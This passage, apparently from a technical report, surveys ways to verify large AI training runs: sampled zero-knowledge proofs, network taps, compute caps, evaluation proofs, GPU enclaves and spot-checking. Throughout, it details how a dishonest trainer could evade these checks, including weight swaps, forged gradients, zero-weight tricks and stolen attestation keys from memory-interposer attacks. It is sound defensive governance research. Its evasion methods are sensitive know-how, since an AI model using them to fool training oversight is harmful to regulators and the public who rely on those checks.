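The scheme checks 4,605 entries per matrix by default. If 1% of the entries are wrong, the chance of missing them all is about $10^{-20}$. But if the Trainer changes only one entry in a million, these checks catch it about 0.5% of the time. Raising that to 99% would take about 4.6 million checks. Nobody has worked out how much a Trainer could gain from such sparse changes, and the group lists this as an open problem.

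The same formula applies to steps, but it gives a much weaker guarantee because each step takes longer to prove, so the Verifier can check fewer of them. If the Trainer falsifies 1% of the steps and the Verifier checks 1,000, the chance of missing every falsified step is about $4.3 \times 10^{-5}$, or 1 in 23,000. This chance is by far the largest term in the group's error bound for the whole run, so the overall guarantee falls far short of the $10^{-20}$ figure for a single matrix.

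A single false step is the hardest to catch by sampling. In a run of 100,000 steps, a sample of 1,000 includes it only 1% of the time, and one false step can replace the entire model. The Trainer could train a second model on other machines, run the declared training honestly up to step 50,000, and then present the second model's weights as the result of that step. If it continues honestly from there, every other step passes.

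A small extra proof for every step might prevent this. AdamW normally moves a weight by no more than a few times the learning rate. If the Trainer had to prove that a handful of randomly chosen weights had stayed within that limit, it could not swap the whole model in one step. It would need many false steps, which sampling catches easily. The proof should take little compute because it needs no matrix products, but the June proposal does not include it.

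The group estimates the cost of four kinds of challenge for the 405-billion-weight model, assuming 1,024 GPUs at $2 per GPU-hour. The last column shows its example of a realistic mix of challenges for a run of 100,000 steps.

| What the Trainer proves | Proving time | Price | Number in the mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| One operation | about 20 seconds | $12 | 10,000 |
| One layer, forward or backward | about 1.8 minutes | $60 | 500 |
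| Six consecutive layers | about 11 minutes | $360 | 100 |
| A full step | about 7 hours | $14,000 | 10 |

The mix would cost about $326,000, or 0.33% of the training budget, but it does not achieve the 1-in-23,000 chance of escape. That figure assumes checks on 1,000 steps, and proving that many in full would cost $14 million, or 14% of the budget. With only ten full steps proved, a Trainer that falsified 1% of its steps would escape those proofs about 90% of the time. The 10,000 single-operation checks would probably catch a Trainer that made up whole steps, but they would help much less against one that altered a single operation among the thousands in a step.

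The estimate for proving a full step also looks too low. It assumes 2,048 tokens, but a run with Llama's total computation and 100,000 steps would process more than 150 million tokens per step, by the usual rule of six operations per weight per token. Each entry in a weight's gradient is a sum over all those tokens, so either the proof has to cover much longer sums, or the Trainer has to commit to each GPU's partial sum and the Verifier has to sample among those too.

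### Why the Verifier also has to watch the network

The Trainer produces all the commitments itself, and the proofs show only that the committed numbers are consistent with one another. This is enough for the hospital, which wants to know about the weights it receives. But a regulator wants to know what a cluster of 16,000 GPUs was doing, and a Trainer could submit a consistent record of a harmless run, computed on a few machines, while the rest of the cluster trained something else.

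The fictitious run might take very little computing. Xia and colleagues cite an attack on proofs of inference in which a provider keeps the declared architecture but chooses weights that reduce the computation to that of a much smaller model, and the proof still verifies. A similar trick could work for training. If all the weights into and out of a group of neurons start at zero, their gradients are zero, so the weights never change and the Trainer can skip them. A declared model with 400 billion weights could then take no more computing than one with a billion.

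Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues therefore add an independent record of the traffic between machines, which must exchange weights, gradients or activations at every step. They prefer to record it with a physical tap, a passive device that the Verifier owns and installs on the network links. The alternative is a SmartNIC, a network card with its own processor, whose firmware hashes the traffic and signs the result. Either device builds a Merkle tree over the messages. When the Verifier challenges a value that crossed the network, the Trainer must prove that the value appears both in its committed tensor and at the right place in the recorded message.

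The Trainer hashes with Poseidon, which was designed for zero-knowledge circuits and takes about 75 constraints per hash, compared with 7,500 for SHA-256. The network device uses SHA-256 because Poseidon is too slow on ordinary chips to keep up with the traffic.

This record makes a proof-based scheme depend on hardware again. A tap can be trusted only as far as the Verifier controls it, and it has to cover every link. A SmartNIC sits in the Trainer's own building and relies on a manufacturer's keys, much as a quote does. The group considers the card weaker against well-resourced opponents and recommends it only until taps are available. Its security analysis assumes that nobody has compromised the tap and that the tap does not collude with the Trainer.

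The devices also have practical limits:

- They see only traffic between machines. The eight GPUs inside one machine exchange data over NVLink, where neither device can observe them.
- NVIDIA's communication library decides how to split tensors into messages, and the layout changes with its settings. Matching recorded bytes to tensors is the design's central unsolved engineering problem.
- An open, verified tap that can hash 400 gigabits per second does not exist yet. NVIDIA's BlueField-3 card manages about 10 gigabytes per second, or 80 gigabits, because it has to compute SHA-256 in software.

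Tapping the network also conflicts with using trusted execution environments, because clusters of enclaves usually encrypt the traffic between machines. A tap cannot match encrypted messages to tensors unless the Trainer can also prove how it encrypted them.

### Enforcing a limit on computing power

The scheme's first intended use is a cap on total computation. Before training, the Trainer commits to a maximum, and each step proof carries a running total:

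$$F_{\text{total}}(t) = F_{\text{total}}(t-1) + F_{\text{step}}(t) \le F_{\max}$$

The addition takes almost no extra work. For a model of fixed size, the specification determines how many operations a step needs, so the total is roughly the number of steps multiplied by a constant. It is harder to show that the model, the data and the number of steps are no larger than declared.

A model with wider layers has larger weight matrices, so its Merkle tree has a different shape and the first opened weight fails to match. A model with extra layers produces gradients that do not fit the declared architecture, and more traffic. Extra steps show up as a higher number of exchanges on the network than there are links in the chain. If the Trainer uses $\alpha$ times as much data as it declared, and the Verifier checks $Q$ random inputs, the chance of catching it is

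$$P_{\text{detect}} = 1 - \alpha^{-Q}$$

Two checks are enough to detect a tenfold excess in compute with 99% confidence. Detecting a doubling with the same confidence takes seven checks, and detecting an excess of 10% takes 49. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that enforcing a compute limit this way would cost only $15,000 to $25,000 per run.

These checks still leave a simple way around the cap. The running total starts at zero regardless of the starting weights, so a Trainer could do most of its training on another cluster and declare the resulting weights as its starting point. The group leaves proof of the starting weights' origin to a later version. One solution would be to derive them from a public random seed and prove that they were derived this way, which would also rule out the trick with zero weights.

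The same mechanism can support other promises, such as that training included no reinforcement-learning phase. A Trainer could also promise that a public classifier flags no more than a stated share of the data. The Verifier would estimate the flagged share from a random sample of records, with a margin of error.

### An estimate for an unbuilt system

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate the Trainer's total overhead at about 2% to 10% of the training budget. Most of this is the slowdown from deterministic arithmetic, which they measured at 1.6% to 8.2%, though only for a 7-billion-weight model on eight H100s. The rest is mainly hashing, at an estimated 0.5% to 1.5% with unoptimised code. Nobody has run the complete system, and the group acknowledges that its assumed proving speed may be optimistic.

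The estimate excludes much of how companies train frontier models. It covers dense models, which use all their weights for every token, but not mixture-of-experts models, which route each token to a few parts of the network. It also leaves out reinforcement learning and training across several data centres. Large runs often split individual matrix products among the GPUs in a machine, and the deterministic settings now available for this splitting cut communication bandwidth by 64% to 89%. The group expects special-purpose code to remove most of that loss.

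Another complication is that GPUs occasionally compute a wrong value without reporting an error, perhaps once in 10,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours. A run of 10 million GPU-hours would then contain 100 to 1,000 such errors, and an honest Trainer could not prove a step that contained one. If the Verifier tolerates a few failures, a dishonest Trainer can disguise its changes as hardware faults.

The group lists 13 open problems and estimates that a deployable proof of concept would take about 36 months. Manifund's *Postdoc work on building affordable zero-knowledge protocols*, a funding request for follow-up work, covers protocol design, and an implementation team would build the prototypes.

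The June paper calls a proof of backpropagation (the backward pass) the riskiest milestone. Abbaszadeh and colleagues proved complete training steps for a network with 10 million weights in Kaizen, and VeriLoRA proves the backward pass of LoRA fine-tuning on models with up to 13 billion. The June paper is therefore wrong to state at one point that nobody has demonstrated such a proof for a model with even a million weights, and it describes VeriLoRA itself as proving backward propagation. Its narrower claim elsewhere, that no one had proved backpropagation for a full language model in native floating-point arithmetic, is correct, because Kaizen and VeriLoRA both use whole numbers. Since existing proofs already cover the mathematics of the backward pass, the risk is whether a prover can reproduce the GPU's rounding throughout it.

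### The more sceptical view

Earlier studies of how to verify large training runs gave proofs a smaller role. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, judged cryptographic methods too inefficient to verify that such runs comply with rules. Shavit's alternative also uses sampling. Firmware on each chip occasionally saves a copy of the weights held in the chip's memory, and the Trainer keeps a transcript with the data, settings and checkpoints. Inspectors then check, for a random selection of chips, that retraining from the transcript would reproduce the saved weights. Governments also track chip sales so that nobody can build an unmonitored cluster.

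Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six layers of verification: security features in chips, network taps, analog sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence. They expect that the chip features and external devices could still be circumvented until research makes substantial progress. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite the same report's estimate that zero-knowledge proofs would multiply the work of training by about 500,000. They argue that this estimate applies to proving all of the training, not to proof in general.

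They are right that sampling removes nearly all the proving work, but the other objections remain. The June scheme relies on network taps, which Baker and colleagues say still need development. Also, a proof can cover only a declared run. Baker and colleagues treat the search for undeclared computing as a separate task, which includes accounting for all the work in known data centres and looking for hidden ones.

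Samples can also be checked without proofs. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes network taps and random samples from committed records. Its first choice is to examine the samples on isolated computers, with proofs as a fallback if they mature. These computers would have to handle confidential data and weights, so both sides would need to trust the facility. If the aim is only to prevent frontier training, a Verifier might not need to examine training at all. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* proposes checking that a data centre's work has a property that inference naturally has and frontier training necessarily lacks.

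### Proving how the finished model performs

The other way to save work is to skip the training steps and prove only the result. zkLLMPoT, which Liang and colleagues published in October 2026, proves how well a committed model does on a test. The auditor first chooses a measure, such as the loss, and an acceptable range. The Trainer then fixes the circuit and commits to the weights before the auditor sends the test sequences. The Trainer runs the model on them and proves the resulting value, and the auditor accepts if the value falls within the range.

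This order stops the Trainer from tuning the model to the test. After an audit the Trainer knows the sequences, so an audit of a later version needs new ones. The proof covers a single forward pass, so the time to produce it doesn't depend on the number of training steps.

| | Four models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights | Model with 13 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Proving the covered operations | 41–59 s | 131 s |
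| Committing to the weights, once per model | 138–206 s | roughly half an hour |
| Verifying | under 0.5 s | under 0.5 s |

These times are for one sequence of 512 tokens on an A100. Liang and colleagues measured the main operations separately, on artificial data of the right dimensions, and added up the results. They did not time a complete proof for a real model. The proving times also exclude commitments to the intermediate values, which the Trainer must make again for each audit. A thorough test needs many sequences, and 1,000 sequences at 50 seconds each would take about 14 hours.

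These times may fall further. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on an AI verification workshop, calls real-time proofs of inference for frontier models increasingly plausible in the coming years.

The auditor can choose other measures without changing most of the circuit. The difference in loss between two groups of texts can indicate unfairness, and a suspiciously low loss on one text can suggest that the model memorised it. Loss can also show whether fine-tuning worked. Liang and colleagues cite earlier work in which further training on biomedical text reduced the loss on new biomedical text from 1.32 to 0.99. The hospital could use a threshold on this loss to confirm that the model it received had learned from medical text.

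But the proof doesn't show which data the Trainer used or how. A company that ignored the 5% cap, trained on stolen records or bought the model from someone else could pass the same test. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that their proof covers only the committed weights and the chosen measure, unlike earlier proofs of training. Despite its name, zkLLMPoT therefore proves only the result of an evaluation. That evaluation covers only the sequences the auditor sends, so a model that misbehaves in response to one secret phrase would probably pass.

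For simple models, a proof about the result can still involve the data. *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025) describes a proof that a model is close to the best possible one for a committed dataset. This works for methods such as logistic regression, where there is a single best set of weights and a small gradient over the whole dataset shows that the model is near it. The Trainer's choice of random seed then matters little, because every honest run ends with nearly the same weights. Neural networks have no single best set of weights, so the method does not extend to language models.

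ZkAudit, the system from *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, links the result to the data for neural networks as well. As Allen and colleagues describe it, the Trainer commits to the data and weights and proves that the weights came from training. Auditors can then ask for the value of any function of the data and weights. This requires proving the training itself, which Liang and colleagues list at 328 seconds per step for an image model with 3.5 million weights.

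### Proving one property of the training

A Verifier may care about just one feature of the process. The hospital might want assurance that the finished weights reveal almost nothing about any individual patient. Differentially private training does this by limiting each record's influence before it adds noise. At each step, the Trainer computes a separate gradient $g_i$ for every record, shortens any that exceed a length $C$, adds them up and adds noise:

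$$\tilde g = \sum_i g_i \cdot \min\!\left(1, \frac{C}{\lVert g_i \rVert}\right) + \mathcal N(0, \sigma^2 C^2 I)$$

If $C$ is 1, a gradient of length 5 shrinks to length 1 and one of length 0.5 stays the same. $\sigma$ sets the amount of noise. A proof has to cover the shortening, the amount of noise and the source of the random numbers. That source can be a seed that both the Trainer and the auditor contribute to.

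Confidential-DPproof, which Shamsabadi and colleagues published in 2024, was an early system for this. Liang and colleagues list it at 100 hours for a logistic-regression model with 41,000 weights. The auditor had to stay online throughout and had no proof to show anyone else afterward. VeriDP, from 2026, is much faster. When Xia and colleagues ran it on an ordinary processor, it took 10.6 seconds to prove one step for a network with about 102,000 weights. The proof was 3.9 kilobytes and took well under a millisecond to check. Memory is the main obstacle to larger models.

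Proving even this narrow claim requires proving the backward pass for every record, and Liang and colleagues note that Confidential-DPproof does so. The privacy guarantee holds only if each $g_i$ depends on a single record. If the Trainer could make up the gradients, it could hide details about one patient in the gradients of a hundred others without exceeding the permitted length. The proof can leave out the learning rate and the rest of the optimizer, which act after the noise is added and cannot weaken the guarantee.

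Sampling is a poor way to reduce this work because a single step without noise breaks the privacy guarantee for the patients in that batch, whereas a few wrong gradients among millions may barely change what a model can do.

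## Letting the enclave vouch for the arithmetic

Proofs require less computation when they cover only a sample of steps, or only one property of a run, which helps a Verifier who does not want to trust the Trainer's hardware. A Verifier who is willing to trust it can more simply rely on an enclave that covers both the processor and the GPU. The enclave's quote identifies the program that did the arithmetic, so a separate proof of the same arithmetic seems redundant.

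### The case against paying for a proof

The approved program can contain the whole training loop and end by requesting a quote that covers the final weights, as PAL\*M does. If the hardware works as designed, no other program could have changed the weights during training, so they must be what the declared code computed from the declared data. The quote covers every step of the floating-point run itself, so the Verifier does not have to determine how far a whole-number version differs from it. This approach works for any model the program can train, including the mixture-of-experts models that the June proposal for sampled proofs leaves out.

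The hospital needs protected GPUs in any case, because the company could otherwise read the records while training or computing a proof. Once the company has installed these GPUs, producing evidence about the arithmetic takes almost no extra work.

Allen and colleagues describe training inside a TEE as a promising option for hospitals that want to build a diagnostic model from their combined records. Federated learning would keep the records separate, but it requires more communication, tends to produce a less accurate model and does not stop a participant from sending false updates. An enclave can take in all the records, release only the finished model and attest to who contributed data.

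This argument holds for a Verifier who trusts the chip makers and whoever has physical access to the machines. Allen and colleagues similarly say that trusted hardware suits only settings where the Verifier can make assumptions about the party that operates it. Such assumptions are reasonable for a large cloud provider, which gains little from helping the company cheat. A company that owns the machines might extract a signing key and produce a valid quote for a run that never happened, but the key would not help it forge a zero-knowledge proof.

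If the hardware failed, a proof would therefore still be partly useful to the hospital. It couldn't prevent the company from reading the records, but it would show whether the delivered weights came from the agreed procedure, which matters a great deal if doctors are going to use the model. A regulator with no data of its own to protect may care only about the procedure, and has more reason to ask for a proof.

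### What confidential GPUs cost

A protected GPU computes at nearly full speed on data in its own memory. Most of the overhead comes from encrypting the data that enters or leaves it. On NVIDIA's Hopper generation (the H100 and H200), data passes between the CPU and the GPU through encrypted buffers, which slows training. Published figures for these chips often come from workloads other than training. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (2024), for example, measured only language-model inference, which has no gradients to exchange.

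Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, examined training in which every GPU holds a full copy of the model and processes different examples. The GPUs must average their gradients at every step. They form a ring, and each GPU passes a piece of its gradient to its neighbour, which adds its own piece and passes on the sum. With $n$ GPUs, it takes $n-1$ rounds to add up the pieces and another $n-1$ to distribute the totals. In each round, every GPU encrypts one piece and decrypts another. The training software also splits the gradient into $k$ parts so that it can start averaging before the backward pass ends. The number of encryptions and decryptions per GPU in one training step is therefore

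$$4k(n-1)$$

For GPT-2-XL, an older language model with 1.5 billion weights, $k$ was 142, so four GPUs needed 1,704 operations each. Without encryption, the averaging took at most 2.6% of the step. With encryption, the whole step took 41.6 times as long. The average slowdown across six models was 8.7-fold. Encrypting a piece ten times the size took only 1.6 times as long, so sending fewer, larger pieces reduced GPT-2-XL's time to 3.03 times what it was without protection.

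These figures probably overstate the problem for real training. When training GPT-2, Lee and colleagues gave each GPU only one text at a time, so the GPUs did little computation for each exchange of gradients. They also wrote their own encryption code, because NVIDIA had not released drivers for protected training on several GPUs. They compared this code with the real protections on a single H100 and found a difference of at most 16%, but that comparison could not cover the links between GPUs.

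H100 systems can avoid most of this overhead by leaving the NVLink traffic between GPUs unencrypted. NVIDIA's mode for this, Protected PCIe, requires a fixed group of eight GPUs and treats the links as secure. That is a poor assumption if the Trainer owns the machine and can attach a probe to it.

Blackwell GPUs encrypt these links, and *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* reports measurements made with the real drivers. The tests ran on one machine with eight B200s, once with the protections on and once with them off. The table compares the results with those for emulated encryption.

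| Set-up | Workload | Effect of protection |
|---|---|---|
| Four GPUs, emulated encryption, default settings | Training, six models | 8.7 times as long on average |
| Four GPUs, emulated encryption, larger pieces | Training GPT-2-XL | 3.03 times as long |
| Eight B200s, 16-bit numbers | Training a 41-billion-weight model | 13% longer |
| Eight B200s, 8-bit numbers | Training the same model | 24% longer |
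| Eight B200s | Training a 43-billion-weight mixture-of-experts model | 11% longer |
| One to eight B200s, well configured | Inference | About 1–3% lower throughput |
| One B200, unmodified serving software | Inference | About 35–39% lower throughput |

The paper's headline loss of 1–3% applies only to inference. Training loses more because the GPUs exchange so much data, and encryption cut the bandwidth between them by 11–18%. It is unclear why the loss was larger with 8-bit numbers. The paper's explanation is that communication takes up more of a shorter step, but without protection the 8-bit steps took 14.5 seconds, longer than the 13.95 seconds for 16-bit steps.

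Even a 24% overhead is far less than the roughly thousandfold overhead of proving a LoRA step. But these results cover a single machine, and large models train on hundreds or thousands. With protection on, a GPU cannot send data directly to a network card, so the data must pass through the processors at both ends, using the same slow encrypted buffers. The Blackwell tests did not measure this traffic, and Lee and colleagues expect encryption by the processors to become the main bottleneck. The 11–13% figure is therefore a reasonable guide to the overhead of the hospital's fine-tuning job, but not to that of pre-training a frontier model.

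### Checking an untrusted GPU

Many data centres still use GPUs without these protections, such as NVIDIA's A100. A Verifier can leave the GPU outside the trusted boundary if an enclave on the CPU checks the GPU's results. This saves time only if checking a result takes much less work than computing it. Matrix products, which make up most of the work in training, have this property.

In 1977 the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published a simple test for them. To check whether $C = AB$, the enclave picks a random vector $s$ and tests whether

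$$Cs = A(Bs)$$

Computing both sides takes only matrix-vector products. For 4,096-by-4,096 matrices, the test takes about 50 million multiplications, whereas recomputing the product takes 69 billion.

The matrices from the sumcheck example can show how it works:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix},\quad B = \begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix},\quad C = \begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&50\end{pmatrix}$$

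If $s$ is (2, 3), then $Bs$ is (28, 38) and $A(Bs)$ is (104, 236). $Cs$ is also (104, 236), so the product passes. If the GPU returns 51 instead of 50 as the last entry of $C$, $Cs$ becomes (104, 239) and the test fails. The test would miss this error only if the second entry of $s$ were 0, which happens about 1% of the time when the enclave draws each entry from 101 possible values. In general, the probability that a wrong product passes is at most one divided by the number of possible values, and the enclave can make it as small as needed by repeating the test with new vectors.

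$s$ must stay hidden from the GPU until the GPU returns $C$. If the GPU had access to $s = (2, 3)$, it could change the last row of $C$ from (43, 50) to (46, 48), and the row's product with $s$ would still be 236.

Freivalds' test needs none of sumcheck's commitments or rounds of messages, because the enclave can see all three matrices. The auditor relies on the quote as evidence that the enclave ran the test, so still has to trust the processor but not the GPU.

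*Slalom* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2018) uses the test to speed up inference. An SGX enclave sends each matrix product to an ordinary GPU, tests the answer and computes the non-linear functions itself. In VGG16, an image network, those functions account for about 1.5% of the computation on a CPU. The enclave can also hide an input $x$ from the GPU by adding random numbers $r$ to it. The GPU returns $f(x+r)$, where $f$ is the matrix operation, and the enclave subtracts $f(r)$, which it computed in advance, to get $f(x)$.

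According to the abstract of *Slalom* (ICLR 2019), the system processed 6 to 20 times as many inputs per second as an enclave alone, or 4 to 11 times as many when it also hid the inputs. An unprotected GPU was at least 50 times as fast as the enclave, so checking still made the system much slower than the GPU alone.

The method is harder to apply to training. In inference the weights never change, so the enclave can prepare $f(r)$ and half of Freivalds' test in advance. It would have to redo this preparation at every training step, because each step changes the weights. The test also needs exact arithmetic, which Tramèr and Boneh obtained by rounding everything to whole numbers. In floating-point training, an honest GPU's answer usually differs slightly from the enclave's, so an exact test would reject it.

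### Repeating a random tenth of the steps

Ge and colleagues take a cruder approach in their September 2026 system for differentially private training. The enclave repeats whole gradient computations, but only for a random tenth of the steps. Earlier systems such as TrustFL and GINN also had an enclave recheck samples of a GPU's work. Ge and colleagues add an account of how much a cheating GPU can gain from the differences the enclave tolerates.

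The enclave holds the official copy of the weights, the optimizer's averages and the random seeds. The GPU holds the training data and its own copy of the weights. Each step then has five parts:

1. The GPU computes a gradient for every record in the batch, shortens any that exceed the permitted length $C$, and sends the average to the enclave.
2. The enclave rejects the average if it is longer than $C$, because gradients no longer than $C$ cannot have a longer average.
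3. The enclave draws a hidden random number. With a probability of 10%, it saves the state of this step for checking.
4. The enclave reveals the seed for this step's noise. Both sides add the same noise and make the same update, so the enclave does not have to send the weights back.
5. Other processor cores repeat the saved steps in the background while training continues.

The enclave issues a certificate only after every check has passed. The GPU must send its average before the random draw of steps to check and before it learns the noise. Otherwise, it could cheat on just the steps that won't be checked, or send an average that cancels the noise.

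If the Trainer falsifies one step, the enclave misses it 90% of the time. If the Trainer falsifies 50, the enclave has to miss all of them, and the chance of catching at least one is

$$1 - 0.9^{50} \approx 99.5\%$$

With ten false steps, the chance of detection is only 65%. But a false step can do less harm in this system than in a sampled proof, where a Trainer might present another model's weights as the result of a single step. Here the enclave makes every update and adds the noise itself, so the Trainer can falsify only the gradient, and the enclave limits the gradient's length at every step.

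The design suits a company that already holds its users' data and has to show a regulator that it trained with enough noise, but not the hospital, because the GPU sees the records in readable form. In the published algorithm, the enclave also loads each batch it checks without comparing it to a commitment, so a Verifier who cares which data the Trainer used would need to add the Merkle check that an enclave can make when it reads a record.

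### A ledger for rounding differences

Because of rounding, the processor's gradients differ slightly from those of an honest GPU. Shortening gradients that exceed a length limit can amplify the difference, because when a record's gradient is almost exactly at the limit, a tiny rounding error can determine whether the program shortens it. Ge and colleagues found that the difference is tiny on most steps but about ten times larger on a few.

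No single tolerance handles this well. A strict one would stop honest runs at the unusual steps, and a loose one would let the Trainer shift every gradient by a little without penalty. The enclave therefore keeps a running account. On each checked step, it measures the difference as a fraction of the permitted length:

$$z = \frac{\lVert g_{\text{GPU}} - g_{\text{CPU}} \rVert}{C}$$

For RoBERTa, a language model used to classify text, it then applies these rules:

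| Difference on a checked step | What the enclave does |
|---|---|
| $z$ up to 0.0016 | Accepts the step and adds $z$ to a running total. Stops the run if the total exceeds 0.088 |
| $z$ above 0.0016 | Repeats the step in 64-bit arithmetic and measures the difference again |
| New difference up to about 0.012 | Accepts the step and counts it. Stops the run if there are more than 25 such steps |
| New difference above about 0.012 | Stops the run |

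Suppose the Trainer shifts every gradient by 0.0015, just under the first threshold. Each checked step adds 0.0015 to the total, so the 59th check pushes it over the limit. At one check every ten steps, this happens about 590 steps into a run of more than 14,000.

Since the enclave checks only a tenth of the steps, the Trainer's total deviation can exceed what the ledger records. Ge and colleagues calculate that all the tolerated differences in an accepted run add up to at most 5.5 times the permitted length for RoBERTa and 9.5 times for GPT-2, except with a probability of up to 5%. In their tests, a difference of one permitted length moved the model about as far as one completely forged step. By that rough conversion, a Trainer aiming for the effect of 50 forged steps on GPT-2 could get the effect of 9.5 steps from tolerated differences and would have to forge the other 40.5. This would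 reduce the chance of detection only from 99.5% to about 98.6%.

The limits depend on the GPU, processor and software, and longer runs need higher limits. If the limits are too low, an honest Trainer could lose days of work. The group properly estimated this risk on only one new run, where it was negligible. For the other models, they tested the limits only on the runs they had used to set them.

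### Why the overhead is low

The group tested the system with one NVIDIA RTX PRO 6000, a workstation GPU, and a 64-core virtual machine under AMD SEV-SNP. They compared it with unchecked training on the same GPU and with training entirely inside the CPU enclave. These are three of the eight language tasks, with times for one pass through the data:

| Model and task | GPU without checks | GPU with 10% of steps checked | Entirely in the CPU enclave |
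|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium, restaurant descriptions | 302 s | 315 s (4.4% longer) | 2,549 s (8.4 times as long) |
| RoBERTa Large, matching questions | 1,724 s | 1,911 s (10.8% longer) | 15,590 s (9.0 times as long) |
| RoBERTa Base, logical inference | 632 s | 726 s (14.9% longer) | 5,023 s (8.0 times as long) |

Across all eight tasks, checking lengthened training by 4.4% to 14.9%, whereas training entirely in the enclave took 8.0 to 9.2 times as long as on the GPU. Ge and colleagues extrapolated the enclave times from five steps because full runs would have taken hours or days.

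The overhead is low because the checks run in the background and the processor is just fast enough to keep up. If the processor takes about nine times as long as the GPU to compute a step, it can repeat a tenth of the steps in about 90% of the time the GPU needs for all of them. When 15% of steps were checked, the processor fell behind and the overhead rose to as much as 30.2%. For a small image network, where the processor was 20 times slower than the GPU, checking 5% of steps led to an overhead of 30.6%.

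This relationship probably limits the method for larger models. The largest language models tested had roughly 350 million weights, and the group fine-tuned them with LoRA. If a processor were 100 times slower than the GPUs it checked, it could repeat only about 1% of the steps without delaying training. It would then have about a 39% chance of catching a Trainer that falsified 50 steps. More processors would help, but each would have to run its own attested enclave.

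### What a few false steps can achieve

A sample that usually misses a handful of false steps is acceptable only if those steps can achieve little. Ge and colleagues tested this with a Trainer that wants a more accurate model. It secretly trains a second model without noise, then sends forged gradients that pull the official model toward the second one. They tried three targets: the second model at the same stage of training, its closest saved version and its final version. They also let the Trainer forge gradients at the stage of training where this should have the most effect.

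With 50 forged steps, less than 1% of the run in most cases, accuracy gains were under one point on every task except a dataset of shopping records, where the gain was about 2.3 points. On two of the datasets, the group also tried to use the finished model to tell whether particular records had been in the training data. The forged steps did not make this measurably easier.

These results support the limit of 50 for a Trainer that uses one of these three strategies, on these tasks and with this much noise. The group does not claim more. In one of its experiments, 120 forged steps on the image dataset CIFAR-10 barely changed accuracy when the noise was strong, but raised it from 72% to 85% when the noise was weaker. Checks on 10% of the steps would almost certainly catch 120 forgeries, but a cleverer strategy might achieve the same gain with fewer. The group also did not test a Trainer that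 wanted to plant a backdoor.

A Trainer that wanted to leak a record could do far more with a few steps. In an honest batch of 64, each record contributes at most one sixty-fourth of the permitted length to the average. A forged average can use the whole length to encode one patient's record, and the noise is too weak to hide it. Differential privacy measures protection by a number $\varepsilon$: adding or removing one record can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most about $e^\varepsilon$. If $M$ of a run's $T$ steps are forged in the worst possible way and the dataset has $N$ records, the group estimates that $\varepsilon$ grows to

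$$\varepsilon' \approx \varepsilon\,\sqrt{1 + \frac{M}{T}\,(4N^2 - 1)}$$

Ge and colleagues write that the increase can reach hundreds. For one of their GPT-2 tasks, with 42,061 records, 6,570 steps and 50 forgeries, the formula gives a factor of about 7,300. Even one forged step gives a factor of about 1,000, which makes an $\varepsilon$ of 2 too large to guarantee anything.

They argue, fairly, that a Trainer who wants an accurate model has no reason to do this. The company in their scenario also has easier ways to leak the records, since it already holds them. But a patient who reads "$\varepsilon = 2$" on the certificate would take it as a guarantee against every Trainer, including a careless or malicious one. To catch a single forged step 99% of the time, the enclave would have to repeat 99% of the steps, which would take about as long as training entirely inside it.

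## What remains when the hardware or the proof system fails

An enclave that repeats a random tenth of the training steps is useful only if the Trainer cannot change the enclave's program or predict which steps it will pick. Researchers have broken both protections on current server processors and have also stolen the keys used to sign attestation quotes. A zero-knowledge proof can make up for only some of these failures.

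### Losing secrecy, integrity or the signing key

If an attacker can read an enclave's memory but not change it, the hospital's records are exposed. The approved program still runs as written, so its quote can still be accurate. But many enclaves need secrets to do their checks, so a leak can also lead to false claims about the arithmetic or the data. In Ge and colleagues' system, a Trainer that reads the enclave's random seed can predict which steps the enclave will repeat and falsify the others. A Trainer that reads the key protecting the checkpoints can lower the saved count of medical items and give the altered file a valid tag.

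If an attacker can change what the program does after launch, the quote will still contain the approved measurement. The Trainer could make the program skip the count of medical items or attest to weights from another run. The Trainer could also make it write out the records, so an attacker who breaks integrity can usually break secrecy too.

A Trainer with a stolen attestation key does not need an enclave, because it can sign a quote for any program running on any machine. If the hospital's key service accepts that quote, it sends the decryption key straight to the company. Quotes signed before the theft may still be accurate, but the auditor can rely only on those it received before the theft, and victims rarely know when a key was stolen.

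### What attackers obtained in 2025 and 2026

Server processors encrypt an enclave's data before it leaves the chip. In *Poster*, a summary of their TEE.fail attack, Chuang, Seto and colleagues trace the weakness of this encryption to a trade of security for memory capacity. Older desktop versions of SGX could protect 512 megabytes. To protect up to a terabyte, Intel gave up two safeguards. The encryption became deterministic, so the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext, which an observer can learn to recognise. The processor also can no longer tell whether the data it reads back is the latest version.

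Several groups have exploited these gaps with an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between the processor and a memory module. Two of the 2025 attacks worked on servers with older DDR4 memory. WireTap, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, only observes memory, while Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, can also write to memory that SGX protects. Intel acknowledges that both can expose SGX attestation keys. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) puts the cost of the two interposers at $50 to $1,000.

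TEE.fail extended the passive attack to DDR5, the memory in current servers. An earlier estimate had put the equipment for such an attack at about $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues built theirs for under $1,000 with second-hand parts. They extracted attestation keys from Intel machines whose status was fully up to date. On AMD's Zen 5 processors, they extracted a signing key that an application kept inside its protected virtual machine. They did not obtain AMD's attestation keys, probably because AMD holds those in a separate security processor instead of in ordinary memory.

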